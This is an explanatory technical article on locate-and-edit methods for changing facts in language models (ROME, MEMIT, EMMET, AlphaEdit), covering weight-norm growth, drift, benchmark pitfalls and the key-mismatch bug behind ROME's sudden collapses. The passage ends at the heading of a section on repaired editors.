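# Weight-norm growth and model collapse under repeated locate-and-edit updates

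## How locate-and-edit changes a model, and what a weight norm measures

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The network stores what it learned from its training text, including facts, in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Some of these facts are wrong or go out of date, but retraining the whole network to correct one of them takes far too much computation. Locate-and-edit methods (some papers write "locate-then-edit") need less. They select a few weight matrices tied to the recall of facts and change them by formula, so that the model gives a new answer to one question and, ideally, its old answers to all the others.

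A single edit of this kind usually works well, but problems appear after hundreds or thousands of successive edits to the same model. The numbers in the edited matrices tend to get larger, which researchers track with a single figure called the weight norm. At some point the model collapses, losing both the edited facts and its general ability, and often producing empty or repetitive text. Growth and collapse occur together often enough that many researchers suspect the growth causes the collapse.

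### The residual stream and the feed-forward block

The models in this literature are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that much of the early work used, the vector has 1,600 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two further vectors to it. One comes from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The other comes from a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which works on each token separately. With $h^l$ for the token's vector after layer $l$, and $a^l$ and $m^l$ for the two contributions,

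$$h^l = h^{l-1} + a^l + m^l .$$

Since layers only add to the vector they receive, the vector after the last layer equals the starting vector plus the contributions of all the blocks. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. If one block's output becomes very large, the other blocks' contributions have little effect on the sum.

A feed-forward block consists of two matrices with a non-linear function between them. In GPT-2 XL, the first matrix expands the 1,600 numbers to 6,400, the function suppresses the negative ones, and the second matrix reduces the result to 1,600. Locate-and-edit methods rewrite the second matrix, $W$, which has about ten million entries in this model.

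*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the matrix $W$ as a store that maps keys to values, an idea from 1970s work on associative memory. The key $k$ is the vector that enters $W$ when the model processes a subject such as "Space Needle". The value $v = Wk$ is the vector that comes out, and it adds properties of that subject to the residual stream. The matrix can hold a great many such pairs approximately if its entries minimize the total squared error over all of them. Because all the pairs share the same ten million entries, a rewrite aimed at one key also shifts the output for every key that overlaps with it.

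The evidence for this location came from an experiment called causal tracing. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts, then ran it again with random noise on the subject's tokens, which cut the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward outputs around that site recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Later studies sometimes skip the tracing and try every layer to see where edits work best.

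### One edit in two steps

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, give the example of an edit meant to make the model complete "The capital of Malaysia is" with "Singapore". The editor (the program that carries out the method) works at a layer chosen beforehand and at the last token of the subject, here the final piece of "Malaysia". To get the key, it runs the model with about twenty short random texts placed before the subject and averages the vectors that enter $W$ at that position, so that the key does not depend on one context.

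The first step finds a target value $v_*$. The editor keeps all weights fixed and replaces the block's output at "Malaysia" with a free vector. It adjusts this vector by gradient descent, taking small repeated steps that reduce an error, until the model gives "Singapore" a high probability. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, also penalizes any change in how the model continues "Malaysia is a", so that the model still describes Malaysia as a country. The search stops after at most 20 steps, and the resulting vector is $v_*$.

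The second step updates the matrix $W$. The matrix currently maps the key $k_*$ to $Wk_*$, so the edit has to make up the difference $r = v_* - Wk_*$, called the residual. It does this by adding a change $\Delta$ to $W$ that alters the outputs for other keys as little as possible. Finding $\Delta$ is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so we can compute it with a formula, without gradient descent.

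The split between the two steps affects norms because the formula uses whatever target value the first step produces, and the first step limits that vector's length only loosely. ROME lightly penalizes length. Its successor MEMIT, when editing the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, allows the correction to be up to three quarters as long as the hidden vector it corrects.

### Four update rules

ROME requires the new fact to hold exactly, $\hat W k_* = v_*$, and among all matrices that satisfy this picks the one that least disturbs ordinary keys:

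$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*} .$$

Here $C$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over 100,000 keys collected from Wikipedia text, and it shows which directions ordinary keys occupy. The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains. This makes the update "rank-one", meaning that every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same row. Multiplying the added matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly the residual. For any other key $k$, the output changes by the residual times $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k \,/\, k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$, which is zero only if the two keys are orthogonal under $C^{-1}$.

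MEMIT writes many facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, gave up the exact requirement and minimized a sum of two errors:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_k\|\hat Wk - Wk\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{B}\|\hat Wk_i - v_i\|^2 .$$

The preservation term penalizes changed outputs for ordinary keys, and the memorization term penalizes missing the $B$ target values. With the new keys as columns of $K$ and their residuals as columns of $R$, the solution is $\Delta = RK^{\top}(\lambda C + KK^{\top})^{-1}$. MEMIT sets $\lambda$ to 15,000 on GPT-J; a larger value preserves the outputs for ordinary keys better but weakens the edits. MEMIT also spreads each update over several layers, so every edit changes several matrices. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, where the first closes a sixth of the gap to the target, the next closes a fifth of what remains, and so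 on.

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) extended ROME to batches with EMMET, described in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*. EMMET keeps ROME's requirement that edits hold exactly, but imposes it on all $B$ facts together, which gives $\Delta = R\,(K^{\top}C^{-1}K)^{-1}K^{\top}C^{-1}$. With one fact, this reduces to the ROME formula. Inverting the inner matrix is often numerically unstable, so they add 0.1 to its diagonal. They had hoped that exact edits would do less collateral damage than MEMIT's approximate ones, but the two methods degraded the model about equally on four language tasks.

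*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts the direction of the change. It uses the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia to build a projection matrix $P$, which removes from any update the directions these keys occupy. The outputs for those keys then stay the same, however large the update. The full rule is $\Delta = RK^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + KK^{\top}P + I)^{-1}$, where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, whose outputs the method also tries to preserve, and $I$ comes from a penalty on the size of the update. In practice the protection is approximate, because real keys spread at least slightly into almost every direction. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if its eigenvalue (roughly, how strongly the keys point along it) is below 0.01. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, add that the guarantee covers only the fixed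 sample used to compute $P$.

The rules are closely related. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts separate weights on MEMIT's memorization and preservation terms. As the memorization weight goes to infinity, the objective becomes that of ROME and EMMET. As the preservation weight goes to infinity, the update is restricted to the free directions, as in AlphaEdit.

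### Sequential editing and batch size

Sequential editing means applying edits one after another to the same model, each starting from the weights produced by the previous one, so $W_n = W_{n-1} + \Delta W_n$, where $W_0$ is the original matrix. Batch size is a separate setting, the number of facts written in each update. An editor can write 10,000 facts in a single update to the original weights, one at a time, or in batches of any size in between.

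Counts of "edits" are therefore not directly comparable between papers, because one update can write many facts. Fang and colleagues wrote 2,000 facts in batches of 100, which makes 20 updates. In the *Lifelong* paper, Gupta and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts in batches of the same size, which makes 100 updates. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20,877 facts one at a time, so each fact was a separate update. A model that survives 10,000 edits in Gupta's setup has been updated 100 times, compared with 10,000 times in Liu and Zhu's.

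The preservation term also has a weakness that appears only when edits are made in sequence. In ROME, MEMIT and EMMET, the term compares the new matrix with the current one, which is no longer the original after the first edit. Each later edit therefore preserves any damage the earlier ones did. AlphaEdit's extra term for $K_p$ protects the earlier edits, but it does not pull the matrix back towards $W_0$ either.

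### CounterFact, zsRE and the meaning of 50%

Nearly all of these studies test their editors on two datasets, CounterFact and zsRE. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME, has 21,919 records, each with a false fact to insert into the model. In one record, the edit changes Percy Snow's position from linebacker, in American football, to goaltender. The record includes two paraphrases of the prompt and ten neighbourhood prompts about other linebackers, whose position should not change. zsRE is a question-answering dataset, and the edits drawn from it are mostly true facts. Each record has a paraphrase and one unrelated question picked at random. Meng and colleagues warn that the unrelated question is an insensitive test of damage, since an edit is most likely to affect similar subjects.

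Both datasets yield three scores. The efficacy score measures whether the edit holds on the original prompt, the paraphrase or generalization score measures whether it holds when the prompt is reworded, and the neighbourhood or specificity score measures whether other facts are preserved. On zsRE, the right answer has to be the model's top prediction, whereas on CounterFact it usually only has to be more probable than one alternative. Efficacy on CounterFact is the share of records in which the new answer is more probable than the old one, and the neighbourhood score is the share of neighbourhood prompts in which the old answer is more probable than the new one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

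A comparison between two answers has a winner even when the model would never produce either. The MEMIT paper contains a clear case. Meng and colleagues applied 10,000 edits to GPT-J, with ROME one at a time and with MEMIT in a single batch:

| GPT-J | CounterFact efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall | zsRE efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
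| ROME, one at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT, one batch | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

After ROME's edits, the model answers 0.9% of unrelated zsRE questions correctly, down from 27%. The CounterFact results alone don't show this damage, because on that dataset ROME seems to have written half of its facts and its overall score is more than twice that of the unedited model.

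Liu and colleagues report in the norm-anchor paper that after a long run of MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, CounterFact efficacy was 50.95, the neighbourhood score was 49.05 and zsRE efficacy was 0.95. The two CounterFact scores add up to 100, as they do for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B (51.27 and 48.73). One would expect this if the model's output no longer depended on the prompt. Such a model favours the same answer in a pair whatever the prompt, so each record counts towards either efficacy or the neighbourhood score, but not both. CounterFact draws the new answer from other answers to the same kind of question, so the model is not much more likely to favour one answer than the other, and both scores come out near 50. A CounterFact efficacy of about 50% can therefore mean a broken model rather than partial success, and a zsRE score helps to tell which.

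CounterFact also has two measures for text the model generates freely. Fluency is the entropy of two- and three-word sequences, which drops when the model repeats itself. Consistency measures how closely the text resembles Wikipedia articles that fit the new fact. Fluency alone can miss a collapse. After the 10,000 ROME edits, it was 589.6, not far below the original 622.4, while consistency had fallen from 29.4 to 3.3. A model producing varied nonsense would show this pattern. To measure general ability, researchers mostly use standard tests such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and the language-understanding tasks in GLUE.

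### Norm growth and drift

The weight norm in this literature is nearly always the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries:

$$\|W\|_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^2} .$$

A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has norm $\sqrt{1+4+4+16} = 5$. The norm of a rank-one update is the length of its column vector times the length of its row vector. If we simplify ROME by setting $C$ to the identity matrix, the update's norm is the length of the residual divided by the length of the key, so target values far from the current output produce large updates.

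The norm is also a rough guide to a matrix's behaviour. If the inputs are random vectors whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the average squared length of the output equals the squared norm. Real keys, however, are concentrated in some directions and have little component in others, which is why ROME needs $C$ and why AlphaEdit can find directions for its updates that barely affect the outputs for other keys. The norm can therefore rise a good deal through directions that are rare in ordinary text with little effect on the outputs, while a much smaller rise along a direction that many keys share may do real harm.

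To compare models, researchers divide the current norm by the norm before any edit. This norm ratio shows how much larger the matrix has become. It does not show how far the matrix has moved. For that one needs the drift, $\|W_n - W_0\|_F$, the norm of the difference between the edited matrix and the original. With $D$ for that difference and $\langle W_0, D\rangle$ for the sum of the products of matching entries,

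$$\|W_n\|_F^2 = \|W_0\|_F^2 + 2\langle W_0, D\rangle + \|D\|_F^2 .$$

If a matrix has norm 100 and the change added to it has norm 32 and is orthogonal to it, the middle term vanishes and the new norm is $\sqrt{10{,}000 + 1{,}024}$, or about 105. The norm rises by only 5%, although the drift is 32% of the original norm. Small updates can produce this much drift, since 1,024 updates of norm 1, all orthogonal to one another and to the original matrix, add up to a change of norm 32. An orthogonal drift of 10% would raise the norm by only half a percent. If the change points partly against the original matrix, the norm can stay level or fall. In the extreme case, flipping the sign of every entry leaves the norm at 100 and produces a drift of 200.

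The ambiguity shrinks as the ratio grows, because the drift cannot be smaller than the change in the norm. At a ratio of ten, which MEMIT exceeds on Llama-3-8B after 10,000 edits, the matrix has moved nine to eleven times its original norm. At a ratio of two the range is one to three times, and near a ratio of one it is roughly zero to two times.

Papers do not always distinguish between a matrix's norm and its distance from the starting matrix. In the *Lifelong* paper, Gupta and colleagues add a term to the MEMIT objective that they call a norm constraint, $\lambda_n\|\hat W - W_0\|_F^2$. This term penalizes distance from the starting matrix $W_0$, so it would penalize a pure rotation of $W_0$ even though rotation leaves the norm unchanged.

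## Measurements of weight norms as edits accumulate

### Gradual forgetting, then collapse

In an early study of long edit sequences, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) measured weight drift rather than the weight norm. They wrote CounterFact facts into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one at a time. For ROME, they drew four random samples of 1,000 facts, with no subject appearing twice, so that no edit contradicted an earlier one. For MEMIT on GPT-J, they extended one of these samples to 2,000 facts. As the edits accumulated, they tested whether each new edit held, how many earlier edits the model had forgotten, and how well it did on four GLUE tasks.

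At first nearly every ROME edit succeeded, but the neighbourhood score fell steadily and the model slowly lost earlier edits. Then it abruptly lost almost all of them, new edits stopped working, and it failed at every GLUE task. After that, GPT-J completed a sentence about the network that aired *The Tonight Show* by repeating "CBS" dozens of times. Gupta and colleagues call the slow decline gradual forgetting and the abrupt one catastrophic forgetting. With ROME, the abrupt decline came after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample. With MEMIT, it came after about 1,400 edits on GPT-J and about 4,000 on GPT-2 XL.

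Gupta and colleagues measured drift as the distance between the edited layer's weights and the original ones, divided by the number of neurons in the layer. Under ROME, drift rose in steps, and each step coincided with a burst of forgetting, sometimes caused by a single faulty edit. Under MEMIT, it rose slowly in all the edited layers together, then spiked when the model collapsed. The edit that finally disabled a MEMIT-edited model did no such harm when it was made first, on a fresh model, so the harm depended on what the earlier edits had done to the weights. Gupta and colleagues suggest that layers trained together stay compatible only while each remains close to its original form, which is a hypothesis about drift rather than about the norm.

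Two of their results show damage without a jump in drift. GPT-2 XL lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before MEMIT's catastrophic phase began. They also fine-tuned the layer that ROME edits, with a cap on how far the weights could move. This model forgot earlier edits much faster than the ROME-edited one but never collapsed suddenly.

### How fast the norm grows

In the *Lifelong* paper, Gupta and colleagues tracked weight norms while writing 10,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. Both MEMIT and AlphaEdit edited layers 4 to 8. By the end, MEMIT had raised the norms of the edited matrices to more than ten times their original values, while AlphaEdit had roughly doubled them. Neither method writes to the other layers, so their norms stayed fixed and the edited matrices came to stand out from the rest of the model.

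The model edited with MEMIT finished with an efficacy of 49.7 and a neighbourhood score of 51.3, both near the 50 typical of a broken model. AlphaEdit's overall score was 61.9, but its neighbourhood score was only 52.9, compared with about 90 for the unedited model in the norm-anchor paper. The model edited with AlphaEdit was thus seriously damaged even though its norm had only doubled. Its weights had still changed substantially, since doubling the norm requires a drift at least as large as the original norm.

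In the norm-anchor paper, Liu and colleagues applied MEMIT to Llama-3-8B and GPT-J one fact at a time and plotted the logarithm of the norm ratio against the number of edits. The points fell close to a straight line, so the norm grew by a roughly constant percentage per edit. These fits come from a simplified setting that replaced the matrix $C$ with the identity, and the norm may grow at a different rate under standard MEMIT. Constant percentage growth is easy to underestimate early on, because a norm that grows 2.3% per update increases about tenfold in 100 updates and a hundredfold in 200. MEMIT's growth in the *Lifelong* paper averaged at least 2.3% per update, although each of those updates carried 100 facts.

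They also computed Spearman's rank correlation between the norm ratio and edit success, which measures how consistently one quantity falls as the other rises, regardless of the size of the changes. In both models, edit success fell as the norm ratio rose. The correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions during a run will have a strong rank correlation. If the norm rises throughout, the edit count would correlate with success just as well.

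The norm curves in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* allow a comparison between editors. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 single-fact updates to each of four models: GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They ran MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit in three versions each:

- **History-agnostic** versions ignore earlier edits. Their norms grew rapidly, and the models lost much of their language ability within a few hundred edits.
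- **History-regularized** versions protect the keys of earlier edits, as standard AlphaEdit does. With this addition, MEMIT's norm stayed under control for thousands of edits and then jumped near 6,000. Edit success fell sharply at the same point, as did accuracy on SST-2, the sentiment task in GLUE.
- **Batch-equivalent** versions produce, after every edit, the matrix that a single batch containing all the edits so far would have produced. Their norms grew least.

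In Qwen3-8B edited with the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT, the norm of layer 4 rose 25%, from 170 to 212, between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits. The norms of the other four edited layers rose by 4% to 12%. Over the same range, edit success fell from 98.8% to 91.3%, SST-2 accuracy from 83.0% to 81.5% and MMLU from 72.5% to 70.5%, so a layer's norm can evidently grow by 25% without anything resembling collapse.

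The two papers differ on whether the norm grows continuously. In *Lifelong*, Gupta and colleagues report that it rose with every edit. The step-by-step curves in *Rethinking* oscillate, most strongly on GPT-J, and sometimes drop considerably from one edit to the next, so Liu and colleagues plotted only every 400th step in their main figures. Batch size may account for much of the difference. An update for a single fact can point partly against the current matrix and shrink it, whereas an update that combines 100 facts averages out such cases.

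### When collapse occurs

Studies differ by a factor of several hundred on how many edits a model takes before it collapses. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) reports the earliest collapse. The study focuses on INLAY, an editor that keeps new facts in a table outside the model and leaves the weights frozen, but Singh also made sequential edits with two weight editors, ROME and MEMIT, for comparison. Under ROME, GPT-2 XL's retention of earlier edits and its locality (the preservation of other facts) had both dropped to zero by 25 edits, and GPT-J collapsed in the same way. MEMIT kept both measures at 1.0 on GPT-J "through the recorded checkpoints".

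Singh does not say how many checkpoints that result is based on or how many edits they covered. Two other groups found that MEMIT collapses on GPT-J at around 1,500 edits, so the results conflict only if Singh's test ran longer than that. Singh concludes from MEMIT's survival that weight editing is not inherently unstable under repetition, and withdraws an earlier claim that all weight editors compound their damage. A run that stopped short of 1,500 edits could not support this conclusion.

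The table lists the collapse timings with the conditions behind them.

| Study | Model | Editor | Facts per update | Sign of collapse | Edits made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | GPT-2 XL | ROME | 1 | Retention and locality at zero | 25 or fewer |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | ROME | 1 | Abrupt loss of edits and GLUE ability | 100 to 1,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-J | MEMIT | 1 | Same | About 1,400 |
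| Gupta and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 1 | Same | About 4,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, norm anchors | Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 1 | CounterFact score of 60 or less | 400 |
| Liu and colleagues, norm anchors | Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 1 | Same | 4,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, norm anchors | GPT-J | MEMIT | 1 | Same | 1,600 |
| Liu and colleagues, norm anchors | GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 1 | Same | 17,000 |
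| Liu and colleagues, *Rethinking* | Several | History-agnostic versions | 1 | Sharp fall in edit success and language ability | A few hundred |
| Liu and colleagues, *Rethinking* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 1 | Same | About 2,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 100 | CounterFact score near 50 | By 10,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 100 | Score still 61.9 | Not by 10,000 |

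Studies with matching conditions report similar results. Two groups wrote CounterFact facts into GPT-J with MEMIT, one at a time, and found collapse at about 1,400 and 1,600 edits. Collapse under ROME is much less regular, ranging from 100 to 1,000 edits within one study. A single bad edit can disable a model under ROME, so the collapse point depends largely on when such an edit occurs, and one may have come early in Singh's sequence.

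Batch size greatly affects how well edits hold up. In the *Lifelong* paper, MEMIT's efficacy on Llama-3-8B was 96.5 after 10,000 zsRE facts written in batches of 100. In the norm-anchor paper, it was 0.95 after 19,086 zsRE facts written one at a time. The second run wrote about twice as many facts but made about 190 times as many updates. Each update preserves the damage from earlier ones, so errors can build up further over more updates.

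Durability also depends on the model. GPT-J withstood about four times as many edits as Llama-3-8B under both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Durability did not consistently fall with model size. GPT-2 XL, the smallest model, withstood more edits than GPT-J under MEMIT, but Qwen2.5-7B, which is larger than GPT-J, still had an overall score of about 69 after AlphaEdit applied edits for all 20,877 CounterFact facts. None of these studies isolates the property that makes one model more durable than another.

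The outcome can also depend on which facts are edited. In the *Lifelong* paper, after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with the same batch size, MEMIT scored about 50 on CounterFact but above 90 for both efficacy and paraphrases on zsRE. A likely reason is that zsRE's facts are closer to what the model already predicts, so they should need smaller corrections. Before editing, Llama-3-8B answers 36% of the zsRE questions correctly but prefers CounterFact's new answer in only 7% of cases. MEMIT still failed on zsRE, however, when the edits were applied one at a time.

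Finally, the studies define collapse differently. The norm-anchor paper uses the first checkpoint at which the two-answer CounterFact score is 60 or below. In *Rethinking*, Liu and colleagues require the new answer to be the model's top prediction, even on CounterFact, so a broken model scores near zero instead of 50 and problems appear after fewer edits. Their main experiments also keep MEMIT's objective but give each layer its own target instead of sharing one correction among several layers. This may put more strain on the model. Either difference, or their use of the instruction-tuned Llama, could help explain why AlphaEdit lasted about 2,000 edits in *Rethinking* and 4,000 in the norm-anchor paper.

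### What shared timing cannot show

Sharp rises in norm or drift tend to come at about the point where the model fails, as one would expect if the growth caused the failure. Gupta and colleagues favour this explanation, in which the larger matrices produce outputs that outweigh those of the other blocks. They found that the edited layers' share of the activations rises.

Damage to the model could also cause the norm to grow. An editor finds each target value by running the current model, which includes all earlier edits. If those edits have already damaged the model, the search may have to push the output much further before the new answer becomes likely, which makes the residual larger and so the update larger too. Liu and colleagues note a related problem when discussing the explosive growth just before collapse. Their mathematical limits on the norm assume bounded keys and residuals, but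 both can grow with the weights. The jump near 6,000 edits may therefore be partly a result of the model already failing.

Most of the measurements are too coarse to show whether the norm or the scores moved first. The main curves in *Rethinking* have one point every 400 edits, and the *Lifelong* paper tested general ability every 1,000. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues tested roughly every ten edits and found that the neighbourhood score declined from early on, well before the spike in drift, so at least some of the damage occurs before the norm explodes.

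A reordering experiment in the norm-anchor paper goes a step beyond watching two curves. Liu and colleagues took the first 4,000 CounterFact edits and sorted them by the norm of the update that MEMIT would make for each on the original model. They then ran the edits in the default order, with the smallest updates first, and with the largest first:

| Editor | Edits made | Default order | Smallest first | Largest first |
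|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 300 | 85.9 | 84.9 | 51.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 1,500 | 81.8 | 82.8 | 54.7 |

Models collapsed hundreds of edits earlier, or more, when the large updates came first, so the number of edits alone does not determine when a model fails. But by 1,000 edits for MEMIT and 4,000 for AlphaEdit, the scores were close to 50 in every order. The result is consistent with norm growth causing the damage, but the facts that need large updates may be harder in other ways, and a large update also disturbs more of the model's other outputs.

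That disturbance could be a common cause of both the growth and the collapse. The small errors each update adds for overlapping keys can accumulate whether or not the matrix grows. Besides the norm, Liu and colleagues measured the drift and the total change in the outputs for ordinary keys, $\|(W_t - W_0)K_0\|_F$, where the columns of $K_0$ are keys from the model's original knowledge. The families of editors ranked in the same order on all three measures, with the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT the most stable. Because the three measures rise together, their curves cannot show which of them breaks the model. If the changed outputs break it, scaling the matrix back to its original norm would not repair it, because the outputs would shrink but still point in the wrong directions.

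## Experiments on collapse caused by a single ROME edit

In 2024, two groups independently traced ROME's sudden collapses to an inconsistency in the published code that made a few updates hundreds of times too large. Correcting the code stopped the sudden collapses but not the slow growth of the weights.

### Disabling edits

Gupta and colleagues used the term "disabling edit" for the last update in a long run of ROME edits that ended in sudden failure. To test whether the earlier edits had caused the failure, they applied each disabling edit on its own to a fresh model, and every model broke immediately. On average, a disabling edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. The disabling edits still passed the usual test of success, since the model gave the new answer to the edited prompt.

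Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, searched all of CounterFact for such facts. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model and measured its perplexity (how badly it predicts ordinary text) on 50 sentences. They counted any perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse; unedited models scored between 37 and 68. Of the 21,919 facts, 77 caused a collapse in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7B. The worst edit to GPT-J raised its perplexity from 50 to about 184,000 and reduced its accuracy to chance on two multiple-choice tests of common sense and from 61% to zero on a word-prediction test.

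Facts that cause collapse when edited are too rare to affect an average over single edits, which helps explain why they went unnoticed for two years. The standard scores can also miss the damage from a single edit. One edit to GPT-2 XL raised perplexity to 6,275 but received a perfect score for leaving other facts unchanged.

In a long sequence, however, a disabling edit is almost certain. About one fact in 260 disables GPT-J when edited, so a random sample of 1,000 facts contains about four such facts, and only about 2% of samples that size contain none. This agrees well with the 100 to 1,000 ROME edits that GPT-J and GPT-2 XL underwent before collapsing.

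*WilKE* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports the same events as jumps in the weight norm. During 1,024 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the norm of the edited layer rose in steps to hundreds of times its original value. In informal tests, the same edits caused the jumps regardless of the order in which they were applied. These included edits that inserted false claims about Germany, Spain, Nintendo and the iPhone.

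### Two keys in one formula

The key in ROME's formula is an average over prompts with random text in front, which we can write as $\bar k$. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked for a reason in the mathematics why some updates should be so large, found none, and turned to the code. There they found a second key, $k^u$, taken from the bare prompt with nothing in front of it. The code computed

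$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk^u)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^{\top}k^u} ,$$

whereas the correct formula has $\bar k$ in all four places.

The mismatch is easy to overlook because the two keys are computed in separate files. *compute u* averages the keys over the prefixed prompts and multiplies the result by $C^{-1}$. *compute v* runs the bare prompt to get a new key, computes the residual, and divides it by the dot product of this key and the vector from *compute u*.

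For most subjects, the two keys are similar and the mismatch does little harm. But if the keys point in unrelated directions, the denominator can come close to zero. Using a single sizeable key keeps it well above zero, because the denominator is then a kind of squared length.

For example, let $C$ be the identity matrix, let $W$ have a single row, and suppose the edit has to raise the output by 5. The averaged key is (3, 1) and the bare key is (0.1, −0.26).

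| | Averaged key throughout | Mixed keys, as in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | 3×3 + 1×1 = 10 | 3×0.1 − 1×0.26 = 0.04 |
| Update, 5 × (3, 1) / denominator | (1.5, 0.5) | (375, 125) |
| Norm of the update | 1.6 | 395 |
| Change in output for the averaged key | 5 | 1,250 |
| Change in output for the bare key | 0.02 | 5 |

The mixed formula makes the update 250 times too large, but the output for the bare key still rises by exactly 5, as intended. Because the efficacy test uses the bare prompt, an edit can pass it while wrecking the model. The outputs for most other keys change by huge amounts, for example by 875 for the key (2, 1).

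In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured both parts of the fraction in real models. They compared the facts that cause collapse with 1,000 ordinary ones:

| Model | Numerator, collapse facts | Numerator, ordinary facts | Denominator, collapse facts | Denominator, ordinary facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 168.55 | 79.91 | 0.04 | 9.60 |
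| GPT-J | 140.27 | 88.69 | 0.04 | 12.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.57 | 16.52 | 0.01 | 2.63 |

The average numerators differ by at most a factor of four, while the average denominators differ by a factor of at least 240. For GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, dividing the average numerator by the average denominator gives updates about 500 times the normal size, close to the 400-fold difference that Gupta and colleagues measured directly.

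### Why the first token has an unusual key

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the facts whose edits cause collapse have a one-word, single-token subject at the start of the prompt. The key computed without a prefix is therefore that of the first token in the text, whereas in most of the prefixed prompts the same word comes later.

Yang and colleagues showed that the unusual keys result from a token's position at the start of the prompt, rather than from the word itself. In GPT-2 XL, the first tokens of ordinary prompts had the same unusual keys, and the subjects whose edits caused collapse had normal keys when random text preceded them. First-token keys are so alike that they carry little information about the subject. In the layer that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, they lay an average of 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens.

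Part of the reason is probably that each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token gets no information from any other, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains. Models also learn to direct surplus attention to the first token, and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that its hidden vector is unusually long. Yang and colleagues found nothing unusual about the first token in the encoder of T5-3B, where every token can attend to all the others. When they gave the first token the position code of the second, the average perplexity after GPT-2 XL's collapse edits fell from about 19,900 to 1,400, but the change did not help GPT-J or Llama-2-7B.

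Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral put a special marker at the start of every input, so the subject is never the first token. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, editing the facts that cause GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to collapse made these models collapse too. Llama-2's own 21 cases instead involve subjects that end in a full stop, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr." The bare keys for these subjects also differ from the averaged keys, but nobody has explained why.

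On the project page for *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and Anumanchipalli report that disabling edits occurred with CounterFact but not with zsRE. The role of the first token may also explain this difference, since zsRE questions rarely begin with their subject.

Hu and colleagues proposed instead that the jumps occur because ROME edits the wrong layer for these facts. Their tracing experiments suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls the facts in its first five layers, whereas ROME edits layer 17. Their editor, WilKE, chooses a layer for each fact, and it raised the overall score after 1,024 edits from 9.3 to 19.3. The two explanations are compatible, because first-token keys in GPT-2 XL become unusual only after layer 8, so editing these facts at an earlier layer would largely avoid the mismatch. However, changing layers is not necessary, since using consistent keys prevents collapse at ROME's usual layer.

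### The repaired editors

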